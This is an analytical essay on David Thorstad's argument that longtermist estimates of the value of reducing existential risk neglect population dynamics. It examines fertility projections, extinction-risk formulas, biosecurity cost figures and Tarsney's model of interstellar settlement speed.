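# Thorstad's objection that estimates of humanity's future neglect population dynamics

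## How the estimates are made and what Thorstad says they leave out

An existential risk is a risk that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose most of its potential. Longtermists hold that improving the far future is a key moral priority, and strong longtermists hold that it is the most important one. Many longtermists favour work on existential risks, in large part because so many people could live in the future that even a tiny cut in the chance of extinction would save, on average, an enormous number of lives.

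In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that leading estimates of the value of reducing existential risk are too high by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten). One of the three mistakes he identifies is neglecting population dynamics, the way a population changes over time through births, deaths and migration. Thorstad says longtermists count how many people a region could support, when they should estimate how many are likely to live there.

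### The calculation

The usual estimate starts from carrying capacity, the largest population that a region's resources could support. The number of future lives at stake is the number of lives that fit into a century at capacity times the number of centuries humanity might last. A project's expected value in lives is that total times the amount by which the project lowers the probability of extinction. An expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

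In a well-known 2013 example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom supposed that humanity stays on Earth, at one billion people, for another billion years. That makes 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Lowering the probability of catastrophe by one-millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then save 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives in expectation, or a hundred million. Bostrom called these assumptions conservative because they leave out space settlement and minds that run on computers.

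William MacAskill, in the book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), pictured humanity as stick figures standing for ten billion people each. About ten figures' worth of people have lived so far. If ten billion people at a time live on Earth for another 500 million years, five million figures are still to come, enough to fill twenty thousand pages. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, went beyond Earth, drawing on a report by Toby Newberry. Thorstad puts all these estimates side by side:

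| Estimate | Lives per century | Centuries | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth (Bostrom) | 10⁹ | 10⁷ | 10¹⁶ |
| Earth (MacAskill) | 10¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁶ | 5 × 10¹⁶ |
| Earth (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10¹⁰ | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ |
| Solar system (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10¹⁹ | 10⁸ | 10²⁷ |
| Milky Way (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10²⁵ | 10¹¹ | 10³⁶ |

The rows mix different kinds of estimate. The figure of 10¹⁴ for Earth is already an expected value. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the Greaves and MacAskill paper derives it from a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years, with at least ten billion lives in each century: 10¹⁰ × 10⁷ × 0.001 = 10¹⁴. It is therefore reduced a thousandfold for the risk of early extinction, but not at all for a shrinking population. Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold* also combines several scenarios, giving an expected value of about 10³⁰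 lives, which falls between the solar-system and Milky Way rows.

"Carrying capacity" is also a loose description of the Earth rows, which assume a steady population of one billion. That is about an eighth of the present population, and Thorstad says current technology could support far more than eight billion people. Capacity matters much more in the last two rows, where the solar system holds a billion times as many people as Earth.

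### A worked case: biosecurity

To see what such numbers do to a practical decision, Thorstad takes a cost estimate for protection against engineered and accidental pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, imagined a $250 billion programme and calculated its cost per life-year saved as C/(NLR). Here C is the $250 billion. N is the number of extinction-level biological catastrophes to expect per century without the programme. L is the number of life-years lost in such a catastrophe, which they put at 10¹⁶ by assuming ten billion people on Earth for a million years. R is the share of the risk that the programme removes, 1%. Since nobody knows N, they estimated it in three ways:

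| Model | N, catastrophes per century | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 to 0.02 | $0.125 to $0.50 |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ to 8 × 10⁻⁵ | $31 to $1,600 |
| 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | $18 to $50 |

With N at 0.02, for example, the programme saves 0.02 × 10¹⁶ × 0.01 = 2 × 10¹² life-years, at $0.125 each. With N at 0.005, each life-year costs $0.50. Thorstad's working paper mistakenly gives this figure as $5.00, which is ten times too high. The error doesn't affect his argument, because both figures are far below the benchmark he uses.

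Millett and Snyder-Beattie concluded that the programme would probably cost between ten cents and tens of dollars per life-year, and compared this with an earlier estimate of about $2.50 for asteroid deflection. This is cheap by the standards of governments, which often pay tens of thousands of dollars for a life-year. Thorstad uses a stricter benchmark of about $100 per life-year, based on the charity evaluator GiveWell's estimate that the best global health programmes save a life for several thousand dollars. (At $5,000 a life, that corresponds to fifty more years of living.) As a concession to longtermists, he leaves out any long-run benefits of health work.

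The programme costs less than $100 per life-year throughout the ranges of Models 1 and 3 and in part of the range of Model 2. But L is in the denominator, so if the future holds a tenth as many life-years, each one costs ten times as much. L would have to shrink by a factor of at least 200 for the cost to reach $100 in Model 1, but only by a factor of between two and six in Model 3.

In a footnote, Thorstad also objects that Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated N and L separately and multiplied them, although a world with frequent catastrophes also has fewer future people. He claims that multiplying separate estimates works only if the product of L, N and R never varies. This condition is too strict, because the method also works if the three are independent of one another. They are not independent, though, so his objection still holds.

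### What the objection attacks

Thorstad objects that longtermists have estimated how many lives a region could in principle support, rather than how many it is likely to support given how human populations behave. He has in mind scenarios in which population "expands quickly and permanently to carrying capacity". These scenarios assume that the growth is quick, that it is permanent, and that it reaches carrying capacity, and each assumption can fail without the others.

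For most of history, it was fair to assume that people would fill the available room. Thomas Malthus described the pattern in 1798. People wanted more children than they could feed, so when the economy grew, the population grew with it until average incomes fell back almost to subsistence. Industrial societies broke this pattern. They can feed many more people than they have, and norms, values and social structures now do more to determine how many children people want. If so, new resources would not necessarily increase the population, on this planet or any other.

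Thorstad says the estimates also leave out the speed of settlement. Even if settlers eventually fill every habitable planet in the galaxy, they might take so long that the estimate is badly wrong, because sparsely populated centuries contribute few lives and humanity may die out before settlement is complete. Speed matters little on Earth, where the population is already close to the ten billion that the estimates assume.

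The Earth estimates depend far more on a stable population, which they require for between ten thousand and ten million centuries. Replacement fertility, the number of births per woman at which each generation just replaces the last, is about 2.1 in rich countries. If average fertility stayed even slightly below replacement, the population would eventually die out. Thorstad says standard demographic models give a significant chance that the population will fall well below even Bostrom's one billion.

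Thorstad's claim is about what is likely, so he doesn't need to show that a huge population is impossible. This leaves his claim open to replies that appeal to uncertainty.

Thorstad accepts many of his opponents' premises. He works with a broadly totalist view of population ethics, on which the value of a world is the sum of the well-being in all the lives it contains, so an additional happy life makes the world better. He judges actions by their consequences and compares them by expected value. Other critics of longtermism dispute these premises by denying that creating happy people has value, discounting future well-being, or refusing to stake everything on small probabilities of vast payoffs. Thorstad sets those disputes aside, so his objection is relevant to committed longtermists. His models treat every existential catastrophe as extinction, leaving out those in which humanity survives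 with its prospects ruined.

The other two mistakes concern risk. Thorstad argues that longtermists estimate the value of reducing cumulative risk over humanity's whole future, although people alive now can mostly affect the risk in nearby centuries. He also argues that they ignore background risk, the extinction risk that remains after one particular risk is reduced, which may end humanity anyway.

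### Adding a constant risk of extinction

A single formula connects these points about risk to population size. Suppose that K people live in each century and that humanity faces the same probability r of extinction in every century. The chance of getting through the first century is 1 − r, through the first two (1 − r)², and so on. Counting only the centuries that humanity completes, the expected number of future lives is

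K[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = K(1 − r)/r.

The sum includes infinitely many centuries. Earth will not stay habitable forever, but this makes a negligible difference at the levels of risk Thorstad considers. At a risk of 1% per century, humanity's chance of lasting ten thousand centuries is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

With r at 20%, near several longtermists' own estimates for this century, the expected number of future lives is 4K. At 1% it is 99K, and at 0.1% it is 999K. MacAskill's estimate of 5 × 10¹⁶ lives on Earth falls to 4 × 10¹⁰, 10¹² and 10¹³ respectively. It no longer matters whether Earth stays habitable for a million years or a billion, because humanity will almost certainly go extinct before either period ends. The size of the population still matters, since dividing K by ten also divides the expected number of lives by ten, whatever the risk.

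Delay also reduces the total in this formula. If a region takes D centuries to fill and holds almost nobody in the meantime, its contribution is multiplied by (1 − r)ᴰ. At 1% risk per century, a delay of a thousand years removes about a tenth of that contribution, and a delay of a hundred thousand years leaves about 0.004% of it.

Whether r is constant is disputed. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from the 0.1% annual risk in the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change. If that rate never changed, humanity would have less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting ten thousand years, which the essay treats as far too pessimistic. Some dangers, such as the arrival of a powerful new technology, may threaten humanity once and then pass.

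No one knows the true rate, and averaging over possible rates changes the answer greatly. If a constant 20% and a constant 0.1% are equally likely, the expected number of lives is about 500K, but putting the average of the two rates into the formula gives about 9K. The formula is therefore reliable only for a given r. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of 10¹⁴ already allows for extinction, so applying the formula to it replaces their view of humanity's chances with a gloomier one rather than filling a gap.

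### From working paper to journal, and the word "mistake"

Thorstad began publishing the argument on 27 May 2023, in a series on the blog Reflective Altruism. Eevee and Thorstad (2023) then brought the series to the Effective Altruism Forum with *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk (Part 1)*. The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, where Thorstad worked, issued the working paper that July. The philosophy journal *Ethics* published the article online in September 2024 and in print that October as Thorstad's *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2024), dropping the word "Three" from the working paper's title.

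At least one claim in the introduction changed between submission and publication. The submitted draft, like the working paper, said that under many assumptions the value of reducing existential risk "will be far from astronomical". Thorstad later recalled on the Forum that a referee found this too weak. The published version says that under many assumptions "short-termist interventions will be more valuable than long-termist interventions", even in models that leading effective altruists have proposed. This claim is stronger, because a project can be worth far less than the astronomical figures and still be more valuable than distributing bed nets.

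Thorstad also rewrote part of the section on demography after listeners at his talks asked whether he was uncertain about demographic forecasts. He mentioned the change in *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*, an episode of the podcast Bio(un)ethical, but did not say which draft he meant. Leah Pierson, one of the hosts, posted a rough transcript under Mathers (2025), *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*. In the working paper, Thorstad already concedes that the forecasts may be wrong, and adds that rejecting the most pessimistic ones is not enough to justify assuming that the population will reach carrying capacity.

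In the same interview he described his wider strategy as "shedding zeros". Longtermists start with a lead of perhaps ten or fifteen orders of magnitude, and they answer any single objection by saying that their case can survive the loss. Thorstad doubts that it can survive all the losses together. Mathers points out that Thorstad has probably looked less hard for omissions that make the estimates too low than for those that make them too high.

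Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, objected to the word "mistake" in the title of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, calling the framing "a bit insulting to your peers". He reads the title as an allusion to Derek Parfit's "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics". Parfit had attacked calculations built into common-sense morality, such as crediting each person with an equal share of a benefit that several people produce together. Ord argues that Thorstad changes only the empirical assumptions about risk and population that go into the moral calculation, not the calculation itself.

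He also defended carrying capacity as a rough proxy for long-run population. He allowed that it is probably a poor guide in many situations, but thought it was probably better than extrapolating today's growth patterns over millions of years. The separate figures for Earth, the solar system and the galaxy already show how much the answer depends on scale. Ord agreed that adding a case of permanent population collapse would improve the set, though he thought it would make little difference to the expected value.

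Ord is right about the label, since Thorstad explicitly accepts the moral premises and the remaining disagreement is about demography. The figure of 10³⁶ lives is a sound estimate of how many people the galaxy could hold. Using it as an expected value requires multiplying it by the probability that people will fill the galaxy, which depends on how populations behave.

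## A humanity that stays on Earth

Most forecasters expect the world's population to peak this century and then shrink. The longtermist estimates for Earth instead assume that it will stay at one or ten billion for up to a billion years. Thorstad contrasts these estimates with a projection by the economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears that only 20 to 30 billion more people will be born, less than a millionth of MacAskill's figure.

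### The projection

Geruso and Spears (2023), in *With a Whimper*, estimated that there would be fewer than 30 billion future lives if the whole world settled at a fertility rate that is already common today. The final version, *Depopulation and Longtermism*, appeared in the 2025 collection *Essays on Longtermism* with the same figure.

Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2024) explain the method in *Long-term population projections*. For each country, they track every birth cohort as it ages, has children and dies. They follow the UN's 2022 medium projection up to 2100. After that, they raise or lower each country's birth rates by 3% every five years until fertility reaches a chosen long-run level, and they let life expectancy rise to 100. They ignore migration, which barely affects the world total.

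The central case uses 1.66 births per woman, the American rate in 2020. About 120 billion people have been born so far, and on this assumption only 26 billion more ever will be. Geruso and Spears also tried other rates:

| Long-run fertility | Where it is normal now | Share of all births still to come | Births fall below 10 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | South America | 23% | 2660 |
| 1.66 | United States | 18% | 2445 |
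| 1.5 | Europe | 15% | 2345 |
| 1.2 | East Asia | 14% | 2280 |
| 1.0 | South Korea | 14% | 2270 |

The 23% in the top row corresponds to about 36 billion births, somewhat more than the 30 billion Thorstad reports for that case. The lower rows barely differ from one another, partly because all five cases use the UN's population projection to 2100, which accounts for roughly 10 billion births.

Geruso and Spears present these totals as conditional on fertility settling at these levels. They write that "there is something silly about following the projection down forever". They worry that a few centuries of low fertility could leave humanity small enough for a modest disaster to wipe it out, and they want longtermists to work on the problem. Thorstad uses the same numbers to argue that preventing extinction is worth less.

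Newer forecasts also point downwards, though they differ on how far. The UN's 2024 revision projects that the population will peak at 10.3 billion in 2082 and fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. According to *Why has low fertility become a polarized issue?*, which cites these figures, the UN has been lowering its projections since 2015. In August 2026, Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick forecast a peak of only nine billion, in 2056. They think world fertility may drop below replacement in 2026, for the first time in history, as the Chinese outlet 红星新闻 (Red Star News) reported in *新研究* (2026).

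Samir KC is one of the few demographers who look beyond 2100. The Austrian research institute IIASA describes his projections to 2300 in *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026). In his central scenario, long-run fertility is 1.75 children per woman, and the population falls by 58% between 2100 and 2300, to about 4.2 billion. Two other scenarios end near one billion. A high-fertility scenario ends above 15 billion, more than MacAskill assumed.

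### Why the total is finite

At about 135 million births a year, a generation of thirty years contains roughly four billion births. Call this number B. If fertility stays constant, each generation is q times the size of the one before, where q is roughly fertility divided by replacement fertility. The total number of births is then

B + Bq + Bq² + … = B/(1 − q).

If fertility is 1.8 births per woman and replacement is 2.1, q is about 0.86 and the total is 28 billion people. If fertility is 1.66, the total is 19 billion. The full projection gives a higher total because world fertility takes many decades to fall that far.

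Thorstad says the story does not depend on the precise numbers. That is true for fertility rates between 1.0 and 1.8, but not for rates close to replacement. At a fertility of 2.0 the formula gives 84 billion births, and at 2.08 it gives 420 billion. At 2.1 or above the sum has no limit, and births end only when humanity goes extinct or Earth becomes uninhabitable.

The small total also requires fertility to stay below replacement permanently. Spears and colleagues modelled an eventual recovery to exactly replacement. If the recovery begins in 2125, the population levels off at about eight billion. If it begins in 2175, the population levels off at between two and four billion, depending on how low fertility falls first. Three billion people living a hundred years each, for the 500 million years that MacAskill assumed, make 1.5 × 10¹⁶ lives. So a century and a half of low fertility followed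 by a recovery would cut MacAskill's estimate by about two thirds, while permanently low fertility would cut it more than a millionfold.

### Will fertility stay below replacement?

The record so far favours Geruso and Spears. They looked at completed cohort fertility, the average number of children that women born in a given year have over their lives. Since the cohort born in 1950, it has fallen below 1.9 in 27 countries with good records, and it has not since risen above two in any of them. They also see no force that would pull fertility towards replacement, because couples choose their own family size and nobody chooses the average. The demographers Adrian Raftery and Hana Ševčíková estimate a 90% chance that world fertility will be below replacement in 2300.

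Population forecasts also have a good track record over a few decades. The UN's 1990 projection for 2025 was off by less than 4%. But forecasting is easier over such a period, since most of the people who will have children in that time are already alive. Forecasts over centuries have been much less stable. In 2004 the UN projected that the population would level off at about nine billion and stay there until 2300.

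Karpf, in *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb*, complains that Spears and Geruso dismiss the possibility that later generations will want more children. The complaint is fair against anyone who treats the projection as a forecast for all time, because data from twenty-seven countries over two or three generations are good evidence about the next century but much weaker evidence about the next hundred thousand years.

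#### High-fertility groups

A more specific reason to expect a rebound is that some groups may keep having many children from one generation to the next. These groups would make up a growing share of humanity until the average birth rate rose. Jason Collins and Lionel Page argued in 2019 that because fertility is heritable, world population is unlikely to stabilise in the foreseeable future.

A small, fast-growing group can reverse a population decline, but this can easily fail if too many of its children leave. Suppose that 1% of people belong to a group that grows 1.5-fold each generation, which takes about three children per woman. The other 99% shrink by 20% each generation, roughly as present American fertility implies. If every child of the minority stays in it, the total population falls to about 37% of its starting size after six generations and then starts to grow. The minority becomes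 the majority in the eighth generation, and by the twelfth there are more people than at the start.

If only 70% of the minority's children stay and the rest adopt the majority's habits, the minority grows by just 5% per generation (1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05). The total population falls for about nineteen generations, to 8.5% of its starting size, and takes more than two thousand years to recover. If retention drops below two thirds, or if it stays at 70% but the minority's growth before these losses falls from 1.5-fold to 1.4-fold, the minority shrinks too and the population never recovers.

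Thorstad, like Geruso and Spears, argues that real groups are on the wrong side of this line. Samuel Arenberg and colleagues divided India's population into sixteen groups by education, region and religion, and found fertility falling in all of them. Geruso and Spears expect the same elsewhere. They say that high fertility used to mean six children, now means 2.5, and may soon mean 1.8. Children's fertility also only weakly resembles their parents'. Geruso and Spears cite an estimate by Tom Vogl that, where average fertility is below three, differences between families raise the next generation's rate by about 4%, which would lift a rate of 1.66 to 1.73. They also doubt that the social pressure that holds a small religious community together would work in a group of several hundred million.

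Thorstad adds that selection is slow. In one set of simulations, a high-fertility minority took about seven centuries to have a major effect on world population, which leaves plenty of time for its customs to change.

These are good reasons not to count on the Amish to prevent a decline over the next few centuries, but they are less convincing as a case for permanent decline. Selection has to succeed only once, in one group, before humanity dies out, and slowness hardly matters over millions of years. Arenberg and colleagues rightly conclude only that heritability gives no reason to think growth is bound to continue, though it still may.

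#### Cheaper child-rearing

Technology might also increase fertility by making children much easier and cheaper to raise. Thorstad replies that this has already happened, yet fertility fell. Washing machines and disposable nappies saved parents a great deal of work, incomes rose, fertility treatment improved, and working hours nearly halved in many countries. Part of the explanation, according to Spears and colleagues, is that the alternatives to having a child also improved, and they will probably keep improving.

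The record is a fair test of labour-saving devices, but not of technology that takes over pregnancy or most of childcare, which nobody has tried yet. Geruso and Spears accept that artificial wombs and robot nannies might one day do this. They doubt that anyone should be confident it will happen within 300 years, particularly if the number of scientists and engineers is shrinking with the population.

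Some technologies could help sustain the population without making anyone want more children. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, mention sex selection. To replace themselves, women need to have about one surviving daughter each. If 60% of babies were girls, that would take fewer than 1.7 births per woman, roughly the American rate today.

### What 30 billion lives would do to the costs

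Bostrom's calculation uses 10¹⁶ future lives, so lowering the probability of extinction by 10⁻⁸ saves a hundred million lives in expectation. With 3 × 10¹⁰ future lives, the same reduction saves 300. The eight billion people alive today add another 80, which would be negligible next to Bostrom's hundred million.

For the $250 billion biosecurity programme, 30 billion lives of a hundred years each come to 3 × 10¹² life-years, where Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed 10¹⁶. Each life-year therefore costs about 3,300 times as much. These are new calculations from the published inputs, and not Thorstad's own figures:

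| Model | Original cost per life-year | Cost with 30 billion future lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.125 to $0.50 | $420 to $1,700 |
| 2 | $31 to $1,600 | $100,000 to $5.3 million |
| 3 | $18 to $50 | $60,000 to $170,000 |

The programme now misses Thorstad's $100 benchmark in all three models. Including the remaining years of people already alive would lower the costs by only about a tenth. Under Model 1 the programme would still be cheap by government standards, so a conventional case for biosecurity is still possible even in this future.

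The cost of saving a life through asteroid detection is harder to recalculate. Thorstad quotes Greaves and MacAskill's estimate that early detection work cost 14 cents per life saved, but does not say how many future lives it assumes. The 14 cents doesn't match their main estimate of 10²⁴ future lives, which according to Alexandrie and Eden implies 300,000 lives saved for every $100 spent on detection, or about 0.03 cents per life. With 30 billion future lives instead of 10²⁴, the cost per life saved rises from 0.03 cents to about $11 billion.

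If the 14 cents rests on Greaves and MacAskill's much smaller figure for Earth, 10¹⁴ lives, the cost would rise to about $470 per life, still less than a tenth of the $5,000 that GiveWell estimates for bed nets. So the demographic correction does not by itself show that the early asteroid surveys were less cost-effective than malaria prevention.

### The overlap with background risk

This correction overlaps with the one for extinction risk because both remove the same distant centuries, so it would be a mistake to apply them as if they were independent. At a constant extinction risk of 20% per century, ten billion lives per century come to only 40 billion expected lives. If the population also shrinks as it would at a fertility rate of 1.8, the total falls by about half, to 20 billion.

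The 20% risk alone reduces MacAskill's estimate of 5 × 10¹⁶ lives by a factor of about 1.3 million, and permanent low fertility alone reduces it by a factor of about 1.7 million. Together they reduce it by a factor of about 2.5 million, not the two trillion that multiplying the separate factors would suggest.

Demography matters much more if the risk is low. At a risk of 1% per century, a steady population of ten billion gives about 33 times as many expected lives as the projection's 30 billion, and at 0.1% about 330 times as many. The objection is therefore most damaging to longtermists who expect humanity to become very safe, because their estimates depend on the distant centuries. It adds little to Thorstad's "shedding zeros" strategy against someone who already accepts a high constant risk.

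If Geruso and Spears are right that a small population is more fragile, the risk of extinction rises as the population falls, so assuming a constant risk is too optimistic.

### Recovering from smaller disasters

Longtermists usually consider extinction far worse than any disaster that leaves survivors. Derek Parfit gave the classic argument by comparing a catastrophe that kills 99% of people with one that kills everybody. He thought losing the last 1% mattered most because their descendants could rebuild and go on for a billion years. In another chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden point out that this argument assumes the survivors will have enough children for the population to recover.

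They compare disasters by a "long-term value ratio", which is the percentage of all current and future lives that a disaster would destroy, divided by the percentage of current lives it would destroy. Extinction destroys 100% of both, so its ratio is 1. A disaster that kills a tenth of humanity has a ratio below 1 if the population partly recovers, and above 1 if the loss grows over time.

The ratio measures cost-effectiveness only if, as Alexandrie and Eden assume, governments care about present lives and have spread their spending so that the last dollar spent on each risk does equal good. A longtermist with a little extra money then does the most good by spending it where the ratio is highest. If governments neglect extinction more than other dangers, as many longtermists believe, cheap ways to prevent it may remain, and the ratio will understate their value.

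Alexandrie and Eden apply the ratio to three models of fertility, starting with a disaster such as a pandemic that kills people and leaves buildings and machines intact:

- In the Malthusian model natural resources limit the population. Survivors have more land each, grow richer and have more children until the population is back where it was. The ratio is below 1, and extinction deserves its special status.
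- If social norms determine family size, survivors have as many children as they would have had anyway. A population cut in half stays half as large as it would have been, and the ratio is exactly 1.
- The Barro-Becker model, the standard economic account of modern fertility, has no fixed limit on resources. Higher wages after the disaster make children more affordable, but also make time away from work more expensive. With standard parameter values, losses below 13% partly heal and larger ones grow. The ratio is highest for disasters that kill about 35% of people.

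Alexandrie and Eden warn against reading much into the third result, which depends on uncertain parameters. They are more confident in a result about disasters that destroy people and capital in equal proportion. If a nuclear war kills half of humanity and wrecks half of its factories, each survivor has as much capital as before. Wages don't change, so in standard economic models family size doesn't either, and the population is permanently half of what it would have been. In the Malthusian model, the population can recover if the land survives. Alexandrie notes in a summary of the chapter that if natural resources are destroyed in the same proportion, the population recovers no better in this model than in the others.

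The reasoning also applies to measures that increase the population. Alexandrie and Eden imagine saving a life with bed nets for $5,000 and giving the community another $40,000 of capital, about the world average per person, so that the extra person does not dilute anybody's wealth. In the Barro-Becker model, the population is then permanently larger by one part in eight billion. If 10²⁴ lives lie ahead, $100 spent this way adds about 2.75 × 10¹¹ future lives, roughly a thousand times what Greaves and MacAskill estimated for biosecurity. With only 30 billion lives ahead, the package costs about $12,000 per future life, but the cost per life of biosecurity rises by the same factor, so the comparison is unchanged.

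Alexandrie and Eden don't recommend the package. The figure depends on the Barro-Becker model holding for as long as humanity lasts, and they acknowledge that new ways of reproducing could make the model wrong. The figure also leaves out any effect of population size on technological progress.

Permanence is again the weak point. If high-fertility groups eventually fill the Earth, resources will limit the population again. A nuclear war in this century will then make almost no difference to how many people live in the distant future, provided that humanity and the resources survive. That is also the future with enough people in it to make extinction such a great loss. Alexandrie and Eden concede that such scenarios could dominate the expected value even if they are unlikely.

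## A humanity that settles other stars

The largest longtermist estimates put nearly all future people around other stars, where Earth's limits on population no longer apply. Here Thorstad changes only the speed at which settlers spread. He grants that humanity reaches the stars within a thousand years, that settlers multiply until resources run short, and that they keep spreading for as long as humanity exists.

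### Tarsney's model

He borrows the model from *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023) by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, who compares two ways of spending $1 million. The first is public health in poor countries, which yields 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs, each equal to one year in full health). Tarsney bases this on GiveWell's estimate that vitamin A supplements save a life for about $3,000, and counts 30 QALYs per life. The second is work against extinction, which slightly raises the probability that humanity survives the next thousand years. Settlement of the stars begins at the end of that period, and the model counts benefits only from then on. The expected value of the second option is

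p ∫ [v_E + v_S × n(st)] e^(−rt) dt,

where t is the number of years since settlement began. The other terms are:

- p, the increase in the probability of surviving the thousand years, which is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Tarsney supposes that all human labour over that period could raise the probability by one percentage point, and that $1 million buys two trillionths of the labour.
- v_E, the value of life on Earth, which is six billion QALYs a year, roughly as now.
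- v_S, the value of each settled star, which is 300 million QALYs a year. This is like having 300 million people around an average star, a figure that he calls "more than a little arbitrary".
- s, the speed at which the border of the settled region moves outwards, which is a tenth of the speed of light.
- n(st), the number of stars within the distance that the border has reached. There are 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ stars per cubic light-year out to 130,000 light-years, which takes in the whole Milky Way, and 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ beyond that.
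- r, the yearly risk of extinction, so that e^(−rt) is the chance that humanity still exists after t years.

Tarsney also includes in r the chance that another intelligent species would have replaced humanity anyway. Thorstad leaves this out, which favours the longtermist.

The longtermist option is better if r is below 0.000135 a year, or about 1.3% per century. At that risk, 99% of the benefit arrives within about 74,000 years. The settled region then has a radius of 7,400 light-years, so almost all of the benefit comes from well inside the galaxy.

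### Thorstad's slower settlers

Thorstad objects that these settlers head for the next planet as soon as they reach a new one. He thinks demographers would expect the first arrivals to have plenty of land and little reason to leave. Their descendants would emigrate only once the planet was crowded and its economy had slowed. He allows a thousand years for this and takes five light-years as the distance to the next star. The border then advances five light-years per thousand years, so s falls from 0.1 to 0.005 of the speed of light. The longtermist option is then better only if r is below 0.0000145 a year, or about 0.145% per century.

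A twentyfold slowdown has therefore made the required risk about nine times lower. The number of settled stars grows with the cube of the distance travelled, (st)³, and the integral of t³e^(−rt) over all future time is 6/r⁴. While settlement stays inside the galaxy, the value from the stars is thus

8π × p × v_S × d × s³/r⁴,

where d is the number of stars per cubic light-year. The fourth power arises because halving the risk gives humanity twice as long to expand. That means eight times as many stars, which people then enjoy for twice as long. At a fixed risk, moving 20 times more slowly divides the value by 20³, or 8,000. To make up for this, r has to fall by the fourth root of 8,000, which is about 9.5.

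The threshold hides how much value the slowdown removes. The table gives the value of the longtermist option as a multiple of the public health option. The figures for the slower speed are new calculations from Tarsney's inputs:

| Yearly risk | Risk per century | Value at 0.1 of light speed | Value at 0.005 of light speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.5% | 0.00034 | 0.000012 |
| 0.000135 | 1.3% | 1 | 0.00021 |
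| 0.00001 | 0.1% | 33,000 | 4.1 |
| 0.000001 | 0.01% | 47 million | 41,000 |

In the third row, the longtermist option loses 99.99% of its value and is still four times as good as public health.

The second row conflicts with a figure in the working paper. Thorstad says that at the old threshold of 0.000135 the public health option becomes five hundred times as valuable as the longtermist one. The stated inputs make it about 4,700 times as valuable, so he understates his own result roughly ninefold. The factor of 4,700 is less than 8,000 because some of the remaining value comes from life on Earth, which doesn't depend on the speed of settlement.

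His footnote on the model also swaps the two star densities, giving the low one for the galaxy and the high one for the space outside it. This does not undermine his main result, because with Tarsney's densities assigned correctly, the threshold is 0.0000143, very close to the 0.0000145 he reports.

Longtermists often hope that humanity will be harder to destroy once it has spread out. If a handful of colonies would be enough for that, slower settlement would do little to delay it, because Thorstad's settlers establish their first colonies about as early as Tarsney's do. Tarsney himself doubts that distance offers much protection against engineered pathogens, war or hostile AI, and keeps r constant.

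### The distance between stars

Shorter steps mean slower settlement in Thorstad's calculation, because each step takes a thousand years whatever its length. This makes five light-years an ungenerous choice, although he presents it as generous because habitable planets are further apart than stars.

A distance of five light-years also doesn't fit the rest of the model. A density of 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ stars per cubic light-year means one star per 45,000 cubic light-years or so, with neighbouring stars roughly 36 light-years apart. If settlers cross that distance at a tenth of the speed of light and then wait a thousand years, the border moves at 0.026 of the speed of light. The threshold is then 0.00005 a year.

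The other way to make the model consistent is to keep the five light-years and raise the density to match. Tarsney says his average understates the number of stars near Earth. The slowdown then still lowers the threshold more than ninefold, but the threshold starts at 0.0006 and ends at about 0.00006. Either way, the longtermist can tolerate a yearly risk three to four times as high as Thorstad calculates.

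### Do settlers have to wait?

A thousand years is a reasonable guess for how long a colony would take to fill its planet. If 10,000 settlers arrive and the planet can hold 300 million people, Tarsney's figure, the colony needs about 1,040 years at 1% growth a year. At 2%, roughly the world's growth rate in the 1960s, it needs about 520.

These growth rates are high compared with the forecasts for Earth. If generations last thirty years, 1% growth requires about 2.8 children per woman and 2% requires about 3.8. Thorstad is right to call his scenario optimistic, because the colonists have far larger families than he expects anyone on Earth to have.

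But a colony might send out ships long before it is full. *A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox* (2013), which treats the same problem for alien civilisations, describes two centuries as "certainly enough" for a colony to prepare and launch a couple of ships. A colony that started with 10,000 people and grew at 2% a year would have about half a million after 200 years. Nobody knows whether that many people could build a starship, though they would have inherited the technology that brought the first colonists.

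The same work gives a fuller formula for the speed of the border, which is the distance between stars divided by the sum of the flight time and the waiting time. The table applies it to ships that fly at a tenth of the speed of light, with Tarsney's star density throughout:

| Wait at each colony | Threshold with steps of 5 light-years | Threshold with steps of 36 light-years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000135 | 0.000135 |
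| 200 years | 0.000040 | 0.000097 |
| 520 years | 0.000022 | 0.000069 |
| 1,000 years | 0.000014 | 0.000050 |

The wait has such a large effect because it recurs at every step. If colonies took a thousand years to fill but sent ships onwards as soon as they were founded, each star would start to contribute a thousand years late. That would lower the threshold only from 0.000135 to about 0.000131. Tarsney admits his model is too generous in letting every star produce its full value immediately, but correcting this alone barely changes the threshold. Thorstad's result depends on his further claim that people won't move on until their own planet is crowded.

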